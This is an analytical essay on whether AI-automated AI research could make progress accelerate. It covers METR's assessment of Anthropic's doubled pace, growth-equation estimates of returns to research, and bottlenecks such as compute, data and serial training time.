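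This happens because the index has no natural unit. When a model starts to solve harder tasks, someone has to decide how far apart the easy and hard tasks are on the scale. The wider the spacing at the hard end, the faster recent progress looks. At 1.1, there would be almost no acceleration to explain.

Another problem is that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports this warning from METR. Including every developer's models lowers the estimate to 1.4, which might seem to support the warning. METR's two possible explanations for the lower estimate are that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

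The index also measures only what METR calls well-specified tasks, so Salvaggio's objection to benchmarks with easily checked answers applies to it too. METR accepts that the index may exaggerate the real improvement and says the link between its estimate and broader real-world ability is uncertain.

Benchmarks can also hide progress. Once a model solves nearly every task in a test, a better model can hardly score higher. Bot Mutiny reports that this is increasingly happening to Anthropic's benchmarks. Later in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded from METR's tests of public models that abilities useful for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

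### The redacted evidence

METR's overall judgement that the pace has about doubled draws on both the index and evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR says the redacted evidence included most of what the assessors found most informative, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and give other laboratories "a roadmap" for going faster, worsening the risks. He said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

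He may be right about the roadmap. But Anthropic also gains commercially from secrecy, so it would have wanted to redact much of this evidence even if publishing it were safe. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and said readers now have to rely on METR's judgement much more than is ideal.

Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting that the full evidence makes a stronger case than the published part, but he may be reading too much into it. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Brinsa adds that the team wasn't unanimous about the doubling.

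METR may also not be fully independent. It depends on companies for access, and it acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague with no such conflict review that person's work. These facts would matter more if the findings flattered Anthropic, but METR concluded that the company's public risk report of August 2026 "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

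### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. This estimate is subjective and very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff don't agree on a figure. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

The interviews suggest how AI could speed up research. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try many more. But another thought the biggest cause of the speed-up was probably hiring, which would make Anthropic faster even if its AI were useless for research.

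Anthropic trains its models on more and more compute, which could also explain the acceleration, but only if compute began to grow faster than before. If a company's training compute quadruples every year and its models improve at a steady pace, that pace should pick up only when compute starts to more than quadruple each year. METR had access to Anthropic's figures for training compute and is confident that faster growth in compute didn't cause the acceleration.

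That conclusion leaves open how the company used the rest of its compute. A laboratory could also speed up by running more experiments, or by moving chips from safety research to capabilities research. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped this part of the assessment partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. The inference compute that runs AI agents is harder to treat as a rival explanation, since the agents can't do research without it.

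If AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup, its contribution is smaller than the headline suggests. Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the old rate, an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. Without AI's contribution, they would be improving at 1.18 times the old rate, so AI makes the work about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This rough estimate leaves out any help AI was already giving before October 2025, so the full effect is probably larger.

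The sum matters because people have compared METR's estimate with a claim Anthropic made in August. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. METR compared today's pace with an earlier one, while Anthropic compared today's pace with what it would be without AI. The pace could therefore have doubled since last year even if Anthropic's claim is true.

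METR still thought the claim was misleading. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two. It described that estimate as more likely too high than too low, but also said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

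The difference matters because Anthropic has set a capability threshold based on how much AI speeds up its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR believes that Anthropic has now passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

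So far, nearly all of AI's contribution seems to come from helping people. Staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly as an assistant. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without human help, though some researchers described early "signs of life".

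METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its latest view.

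## What decides whether the loop speeds up or dies out?

METR found that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before. Whether progress keeps speeding up or slows down depends on whether the extra research that better models do outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Economists have an equation for comparing the two, and several groups have tried to estimate its values for AI.

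### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to describe how productivity grows in a whole economy. It is the one that weakened Thorstad's argument about ideas getting harder to find. Dividing it by the level of technology already reached gives the percentage growth rate:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \delta\,\frac{L^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

$A$ is software efficiency and $L$ is research labour. The top of the fraction speeds progress up. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace, but if λ is 0.5, it raises the pace by only 41%. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls this the "stepping on toes" effect, because the researchers get in each other's way. The bottom of the fraction slows progress down as the easy ideas run out, which the same paper calls "fishing out". If β is 1, every doubling of efficiency halves the pace unless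 more researchers join.

In Paul Romer's earlier model, from 1990, β is zero and λ is 1. Ideas never get harder to find, so a fixed number of researchers keeps technology growing at the same percentage rate forever, and a growing number makes that rate keep rising.

The American economy hasn't behaved like that. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and co-authors compared research effort with its results, both across the economy and in particular fields such as farming and computer chips. Between 1948 and 2014, US research effort grew by 5.15% a year, while total factor productivity (the economy's output from given amounts of labour and capital) grew by 1.41% a year. Effort therefore rose about 28-fold and productivity about 2.5-fold. Bloom and co-authors estimate that β is about 3.1 if λ is 1. Each time productivity doubled, it would then take 8.6 times as many researchers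 to keep productivity growing at the same rate.

That estimate depends heavily on the assumption about λ. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tried to estimate both exponents from the same data and couldn't. Effort and productivity both rose fairly smoothly, so 67 years of figures carry about as much information for this purpose as three independent observations. They couldn't even rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort, as Bloom and co-authors measured it, had no effect on productivity. Few people would believe that, but it means the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find relies partly on a prior belief that research effort raises productivity.

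The ratio of λ to β is easier to estimate than either number alone. Suppose research labour and technology both grow at steady rates. The growth rate of technology stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of labour, and the bottom at β times the growth rate of technology. So:

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{\text{growth rate of technology}}{\text{growth rate of research labour}}$$

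This ratio, $r$, measures the returns to research effort. It is about 0.3 for the American economy, so doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 23%.

### When AI supplies the researchers

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, $L$ rises in proportion to $A$ and the fraction simplifies to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Progress therefore speeds up if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, that is, if $r$ is above 1.

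If $r$ is 1.5, doubling the number of researchers eventually makes the software 2.8 times as efficient, which lets it run 2.8 times as many researchers, so each round adds more than the one before. If $r$ is 0.5, the same doubling makes the software only 1.4 times as efficient, and each round adds less. If $r$ is exactly 1, growth continues at a steady percentage rate.

Chan and colleagues point out that how much an efficiency gain adds to the number of AI researchers depends on the kind of efficiency that improves. If a model needs less compute to run, the developer can run proportionately more copies of it. If models need less compute to train, the developer gets a more capable model instead, and someone has to decide how many of the old AI researchers it is worth. They assume that the amount of research the new model can do rises in proportion to training efficiency, but acknowledge that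 this is questionable. Most published estimates for AI also rely on this assumption, because they measure training efficiency.

### Estimates of r

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated $r$ for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. For each field, they used one figure for how quickly software had become more efficient and the number of papers published each year as a proxy for research labour. They started with a wide range of possible values and worked out which fitted the data best.

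The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models, but the uncertainty is very large. The 90% interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, so its lower end is just above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields run from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71.

Counting papers is a crude way to measure research. For example, language models use residual connections, an idea that came largely from computer vision, so counting only papers on language leaves out some of the work behind them. This could make $r$ look too low. If efficiency triples every year while papers on language double, $r$ comes out at 1.6. If all the research that contributed to language models grew by 50% a year, $r$ would be 2.7.

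Ho and Whitfill also estimated $r$ from OpenAI's own inputs from 2022 to 2025. Its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while efficiency roughly tripled. If compute counts for two-thirds of the research effort, which is roughly its share of the budget, $r$ is about 0.96. This method leaves out everything OpenAI learned from outsiders. It also counts growth in compute as part of the effort, whereas the software loop has to run on a fixed stock of chips. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if extra labour can only partly make up for a lack of chips, all their estimates might need to be divided by three, which would put every one below 1.

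In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson were more optimistic about the loop's strength, concluding that the feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues cite their work, along with that of Erdil and colleagues, as evidence that software progress wouldn't accelerate if the amount of research labour stayed the same. The acceleration has to come from AI adding to that labour.

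The best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose contributors test proposed changes by having versions play each other. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of its progress and daily counts of the tests, rather than just one average growth rate. They estimated an $r$ of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is below the threshold, but close enough that the true value could easily be above it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the evidence on software inconclusive and recommends preparing for the possibility that returns are high enough for the loop to speed up.

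Chess also shows that estimating $r$ by simply dividing growth rates can give a badly wrong answer. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, which gives an $r$ of 2.4, almost three times the careful estimate. The method works only once both growth rates have become steady, and Stockfish's progress jumped suddenly in 2020, when it began using a neural network. The estimate from OpenAI's inputs uses the same method.

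An $r$ slightly below 1 wouldn't stop progress, though. With the values for chess, each doubling of efficiency takes about 6% longer than the last. If the first took 4.5 months, software would become a thousand times as efficient in about five years, compared with just under four at a constant pace. So the loop can die out very slowly, and a laboratory might not notice for years.

### Why the estimates may be wrong

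The estimates of $r$ for AI may be too high because compute was growing quickly at the same time. Some software improvements, such as the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), work much better in large training runs than in small ones. A researcher who credits the whole gain to better software is therefore counting some of the effect of having more chips. With a fixed stock of chips, $r$ would be lower. However, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have looked for methods that suit large training runs because they expected to have more chips every year. If no new chips were coming, developers or their AI systems might look for different methods.

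The estimates may also be too low. Most measure only pretraining, leaving out gains from post-training and better scaffolds. They also treat a better model as equivalent to more researchers, when a cleverer researcher may be able to do things that no number of mediocre ones could. But measuring intelligence directly wouldn't necessarily raise $r$. Ho and Whitfill point out that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, and slower growth in the output means a lower $r$.

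The value of $r$ can also change. Chan and colleagues say it must eventually fall below 1, because there is a limit to how much any chip can do, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues calculate what the estimates would imply if nothing else limited progress. They average Ho and Whitfill's central values for the three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency then multiplies the growth rate by $2^{0.39}$, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how long software improvements now take to double training efficiency.

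| Doubling | Time it takes (months) | Total time (months) | Pace at the end, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 14.0 | 3.9 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 16.0 | 6.6 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 17.2 | 11.4 |

After about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's progress at the old pace would take about five weeks. That would be an intelligence explosion in the sense used here.

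If the doublings kept getting shorter at the same rate, growth would be singular, reaching infinity before the end of month 19. Chan and colleagues don't believe this would happen, and the prediction is a sign that the equation eventually stops applying. Economists have tested the equation on growth of a few per cent a year.

The figure of 17 months also depends on the difference between λ and β. The value of $r$ determines whether progress speeds up, and this difference determines how quickly. Chan and colleagues' λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 2.6, which would mean that each researcher becomes more productive as their number grows. Ho and Whitfill call a λ above 1 unrealistic. The data are too poor to estimate λ and β separately, but Ho and Whitfill hope they are good enough to estimate $r$.

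In the next table, the first doubling still takes 4.5 months, but the exponents vary. The second row uses Chan and colleagues' value of $r$ but a λ of 1. The third uses values from *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation.

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time to a tenfold pace | Gain in efficiency by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months | about 370-fold |
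| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% | 23 months | about 4,000-fold |
| 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.25 | 95% | 75 months | about 3 trillion-fold |
| 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 106% | never | – |

With GATE's values, progress takes more than six years to become ten times as fast, and software must become about three trillion times as efficient, which may well be impossible. Yet GATE's $r$ of 1.25 is within the range of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. So an $r$ above 1 isn't enough to expect an intelligence explosion, because if λ is small, progress might speed up only slightly before reaching a physical limit.

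The time also depends on how long the first doubling takes. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that efficiency triples every year, or doubles every 7.6 months. With that figure, Chan and colleagues' 17 months becomes 29.

On the other hand, the calculation assumes the automated laboratory starts at today's pace, and it could start much faster. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least two million top researchers, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs. If the developer has 2,000 human researchers, that is a thousandfold increase. The equation implies that progress would immediately become 16 times as fast with a λ of 0.4, and 16,000 times as fast with a λ of 1.40.

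The second answer is absurd because, as Ho and Whitfill say, even infinitely many brilliant researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes. They would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The equation puts no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it predicts dates poorly, though it's a reasonable way to find out which quantities matter.

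### When people still do part of the research

We have assumed so far that AI does all the research, which isn't true at present. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that also works when people do part of it. The condition uses elasticities, which are the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%.

The loop has three links. More research makes algorithms more efficient, which makes AI more capable, and more capable AI does more research. The strength of the first link is $r$. The strength of the second is $s$, the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency, and that of the third is $u$, the elasticity of research effort with respect to capability. Research effort here includes the work of people and AI systems and the compute they use for experiments.

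If efficiency rises by 1%, the yearly improvement changes in two ways. It changes by $1-\beta$ per cent because of what researchers have already discovered, and it rises by a further $\lambda u s$ per cent because better AI adds to the research. For the growth rate to go up, the yearly improvement has to rise by more than the 1% that efficiency did:

$$(1-\beta) + \lambda u s > 1$$

Moving β to the other side and dividing by it gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

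$$r \times u \times s > 1$$

If research is fully automated on a fixed stock of chips and there is no other bottleneck, a 1% gain in efficiency adds 1% to research effort. Then $u \times s$ is 1 and the condition is $r > 1$, as before. If people still do much of the work and a 1% gain adds only 0.5%, $r$ has to be above 2. None of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates is that high.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

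Cunningham and colleagues then put numbers into the condition. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, and they take its exponential so that adding a point always means the same percentage increase. (The final answer doesn't depend on this choice, because a different scale would change $u$ and $s$ by amounts that cancel out.)

The paper estimates $r$ by dividing growth rates. Efficiency triples each year, and the number of researchers and the amount of compute roughly triple too, which gives an $r$ of 1. It estimates $s$ at about 6.5 by comparing index scores with the compute used to train each model. This assumes that doubling the efficiency of algorithms has the same effect on capability as doubling the training compute.

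They have almost no direct evidence for $u$, so they calculate how large it would have to be for the loop to speed up. With $r$ at 1 and $s$ at 6.5, $u$ has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra index point has to make research about 15% more productive. Gaining a point takes algorithms that are roughly 15% more efficient, so at the threshold each point gives the laboratory enough extra research to produce the next one.

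Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. By this calculation, the loop at Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made the company's research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each point has raised productivity, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When it came out with Claude Code in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is about 9% a point, because $1.09^{16}$ is about 4. Reaching the threshold would have required about a twelvefold gain over the same 16 points ($e^{16/6.5}$).

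Anthropic's staff claimed a twelvefold speedup in October 2026, but this doesn't show that the company has reached the threshold. The claim was about its most capable internal model, which is probably more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. More importantly, $u$ measures the effect on all research effort, including experiments, and making people faster at their tasks speeds up only part of that effort.

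The fourfold figure has similar problems because the staff who gave it were rating Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, and probably overestimated the gain. If they overestimated by as much as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial, the true gain was about 2.7-fold, or 6% per point.

But 9% is an average, and the threshold depends on the effect of the next point. If the whole fourfold gain had come over the last eight points, each of them would have raised productivity by about 19%, which is above the threshold. With a 2.7-fold gain, each would have raised it by 13%, just below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the effect is growing, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. So their calculation is better evidence that the loop was too weak on average from early 2025 to mid-2026 than that it is too weak now.

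The threshold is uncertain too. The next table changes one number at a time.

| Assumption | Gain in research productivity needed per index point |
|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' values | 15% |
| Algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient each year, instead of three | 13% |
| Algorithms become ten times as efficient each year | 7% |
| Research effort grows fivefold each year, instead of threefold | 23% |
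| $s$ is 4, instead of 6.5 | 25% |

The 3.5-fold and tenfold rates are both published estimates. At the tenfold rate, a gain of 9% a point would already be enough. But that rate is hard to reconcile with an $s$ of 6.5, because together they imply that better algorithms alone add 15 index points a year. Anthropic's models took more than a year to gain 16 points from better algorithms and extra compute combined.

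The fivefold growth and the $s$ of 4 are only illustrations, though there are reasons to think the true values have moved in that direction. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. If efficiency hasn't sped up to match, $r$ is below 1 and the threshold is higher. If the newest algorithms need large training runs to work well, $s$ would also be lower on a fixed stock of chips.

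Older research on the trade-off between training a better model and running one for longer offers another way to estimate $u$, without asking staff how productive they are. It suggests that gaining one index point is equivalent to having 15% to 30% more AI researchers. How much this adds to total research effort depends on AI researchers' share of that effort, which should roughly match their share of the research budget if the laboratory spends its money well. For $u$ to reach 0.15, AI researchers would have to account for about half the budget if a point is equivalent to 30% more of them, or all of it if a point is equivalent to only 15% more.

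No laboratory has published that share. Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments, which would again put the loop below the threshold. That could change quickly, given OpenAI's 100-fold increase.

In a note for METR, two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They think the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress is the most uncertain part, and that nobody can rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Laboratories could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI. They could also run a trial that randomly assigns teams models of different ability, which would measure $u$ much more directly than a survey.

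### Faster progress without self-sustaining acceleration

A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a lot. With a gain of 9% a point, the product $r \times u \times s$ is about 0.56. Suppose that without any help from AI, hiring more people and buying more chips would make algorithms 10% more efficient each year. The better AI that results adds another 5.6%, the improvement from that adds 3.2%, and so on. In the long run the total is about 23% a year, so progress is 2.3 times as fast as it would be without the loop.

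But all of it depends on the original 10%. If the laboratory stopped hiring people and buying chips, each year's percentage gain would be smaller than the last. The multiplier is 1 divided by the gap between the loop's strength and 1, so it rises steeply near the threshold:

| Strength of the loop ($r \times u \times s$) | Pace compared with no feedback from AI |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
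| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | no steady pace |

This is why METR's finding of a doubled pace doesn't show that Anthropic has reached self-sustaining acceleration. If the pace had settled, which it probably hasn't, the rough estimate that AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.6 times as fast would correspond to a loop strength of about 0.4. Showing that the loop could sustain itself would require evidence that progress would keep speeding up even if the company's staff and compute stopped growing. Both are still growing quickly, so the pace alone can't show this.

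Because the pace rises steeply near the threshold, a modest change there could have a large effect. Going from 0.4 to 0.5 raises the pace by a fifth, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles it. A company might see a gradual speed-up for several years and then a sudden one, without any change in how its researchers worked.

A loop that passes the threshold may later fall below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of the process it is good at and then runs out of room to improve them further. For example, if a piece of code already runs at half the maximum speed a chip allows, research can at most double its speed.

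## Which bottlenecks could hold it back?

A developer with two million AI researchers would still have the same chips for testing their ideas and would still wait three months for a long training run. The calculation that gave a tenfold pace after 17 months assumed such limits wouldn't matter. Researchers have studied several of these limits, mostly with very little data.

### Compute for experiments

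Extra researchers can partly make up for a shortage of chips, for example by designing experiments more carefully and dropping weak ideas before testing them. If researchers' labour can easily replace compute, economists call the two substitutes. But some ideas may need a large test run before anyone can tell whether they work. Labour and compute are then complements, because extra researchers only make the wait for chips longer.

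The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is 0, more of one input achieves nothing without more of the other. The next table shows how much total research effort grows with a fixed stock of chips if compute and labour start out equally important.

| σ | Effort with 10 times the researchers | Effort with 1,000 times the researchers |
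|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 0 | no change | no change |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, is below 1, adding researchers without adding compute can raise the effective research effort only up to a ceiling. With σ at 0.5 and equal starting weights on compute and researchers, the ceiling is twice the original effort. It falls to 1.5 times if compute starts with two-thirds of the weight, which is roughly its share of OpenAI's research budget.

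Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If compute can easily replace labour, the companies should have bought much more compute per employee, and they did. For every 1% rise in the price of labour relative to compute, compute per employee rose by about 2.58%, which is the paper's estimate of σ.

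When Whitfill and Wu instead measured compute by the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the largest current models, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without more of these experiments.

The same data can give opposite answers depending on how you count compute. Suppose the price of compute halves, wages stay the same and the largest training runs become ten times as big, so an experiment at frontier scale costs five times as much. Suppose also that the laboratory moves part of its budget from staff to compute. If you count units of compute, it shifted spending to the input that got cheaper, as you'd expect if compute and staff were substitutes. But if you count frontier experiments, the input got more expensive and the laboratory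 still spent a larger share of its budget on it, as you'd expect if it couldn't do without those experiments.

Whitfill and Wu say it isn't obvious which version is right. If σ is 2.58, a limited supply of chips needn't stop an intelligence explosion, and the outcome depends on the returns to research effort. If σ is below 1, growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, since human researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI.

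The data are weak too. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. A different constant ratio would give the same σ. But if the ratio changed over time, so did the number of frontier experiments, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong. They describe all their checks as giving similar results, but one of them, which calculates compute prices differently, lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is just on the complements side.

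The best reply to the pessimistic estimate is that laboratories may not need experiments at frontier scale. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that more research could plausibly improve the extrapolations. But these methods would have to keep improving. If experiments a thousandth of the size are good enough, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many. That is a one-time gain, and the number of experiments is still limited.

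To learn more with little effort, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either alone would help only a little but doubling both would help a lot, researchers and compute are complements.

### Training compute

Some algorithms improve efficiency only in large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same standard. Most of the improvements made less than a twofold difference. All the changes they tested, including the switch to transformers from LSTMs,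 an older kind of network, together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes raised this to about 76-fold.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes, the LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If that trend continues up to the size of 2023's training runs, the transformer's advantage would be 352-fold. Dividing compute better between model size and training data multiplies the gain by another 3.7. With some smaller improvements, the total comes to about 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers and the better division of compute account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

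So measured efficiency can rise without anyone discovering anything. For example, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each piece of text, is about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. That advantage doesn't grow as training runs get larger, but if the model is compared with an LSTM instead, its efficiency seems to rise by 63% a year simply because training runs are growing.

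If the supply of chips stopped growing, this kind of progress would stop too. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress. Such limits could also make discoveries harder to recognise, because a method that helps only in huge training runs may look useless in a small test.

But a fixed stock of chips can still be very large. By the same extrapolation, a laboratory that already had 2023's chips in 2012 would have got the full 3,360-fold gain from the same discoveries, most of it in one jump when it switched to transformers. To keep the software loop going on fixed chips, AI might therefore have to find another advance as large as the transformer, whereas the agents in METR's speedrun mostly adjusted settings.

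All this is extrapolated a very long way from experiments whose largest model had 29 million weights. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to them was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though reasoning models also cost more to run.

### The work that AI can't do

Suppose AI makes 90% of a laboratory's work 100 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 10.9, with 10 hours spent on the work AI doesn't speed up and 0.9 on everything else. The laboratory works 9.2 times as fast, and the share of its time spent on the work AI doesn't speed up rises from 10% to 92%.

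| Share of the work AI can do | Overall speed-up if that work gets 100 times as fast | Overall speed-up if it gets 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 95% | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 99% | 50 | 91 |

When AI does 90% of the work, giving it half of the remaining work nearly doubles the laboratory's pace, while making the AI another ten times faster hardly helps.

The share of the work that needs people can also shrink over time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this in a model where research tasks are complements. Greater efficiency gets more AI research out of each chip, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments. If the human share halved every year, from 10% to 5% and then 2.5%, the limit on the laboratory's pace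 would double every year, from 10 times the old pace to 20 and then 40 times.

Nobody knows whether the share would shrink that steadily. The last few per cent might include choosing research questions and deciding who gets the chips, which could be much harder to automate than coding. Chan and colleagues think that hard-to-automate tasks needn't prevent an intelligence explosion if automation advances quickly enough, but they say there are no data on which tasks will stay hard or how much they would slow progress.

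### Data

Language models learned most of what they know from text people wrote. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. Developers also pay experts to demonstrate tasks, but people may struggle to give useful demonstrations to a system already better than they are.

In mathematics and coding, developers have partly avoided the problem with synthetic data, such as a model's own attempts at problems whose answers can be checked automatically (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). This works best when the checks are quick and reliable. If a test takes ten seconds, one processor can check 8,640 attempts a day. A biologist whose experiment takes a week gets 52 results a year from each set of equipment, and some will be misleading.

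AI research has the advantage of fast feedback, mainly in small tests. An agent can change some training code, run it and see whether it got faster. Testing whether a new design works at frontier scale takes much longer and requires enough chips to run the test.

Researchers disagree about how much a shortage of data would matter. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, so better algorithms would relieve a shortage. They also cite Beren Millidge, who argued in 2025 that most of what is called algorithmic progress is actually progress in data. If he is right, a shortage of good data would slow it.

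Cunningham and colleagues suspect that developers can gain only once from filtering out bad pretraining text. Data for post-training may be easier to expand. Developers are only beginning to learn how to build good practice environments for reinforcement learning, and AI could help design them.

### Time

Some calculations can't start until others have finished. A computer simulating a storm, for example, must work out the first hour before the second. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that many problems, including mathematical reasoning, are like this, and that splitting them between more processors doesn't help much.

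Training has the same difficulty, because each adjustment to a model's weights starts from the result of the one before. If every new model needs a three-month run and has to help design the next, a laboratory can't produce more than four generations a year. Better algorithms could shorten the runs, but a laboratory that tripled its training efficiency would have to choose between making the same model in one month and making a better one in three.

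In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that standard growth models leave out this problem, which is why the equation in the last section could predict progress 16,000 times as fast. He adds a limit on how much research can usefully happen at once. The limit depends on what he calls parallelization technology.

Suppose a laboratory has a million AI agents, but its software for dividing up their work and combining the results can keep only 10,000 of them usefully busy. Adding another million agents would not help. Software that could handle 20,000 would double the useful workforce. Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate several AI agents on one project, are an early example of such software.

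The outcome depends on how fast the limit rises. If it rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the standard models still hold. If it rises more slowly than that, but faster than the technology the researchers are improving, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it keep accelerating. In Trammell's model, an $r$ above 1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an explosion.

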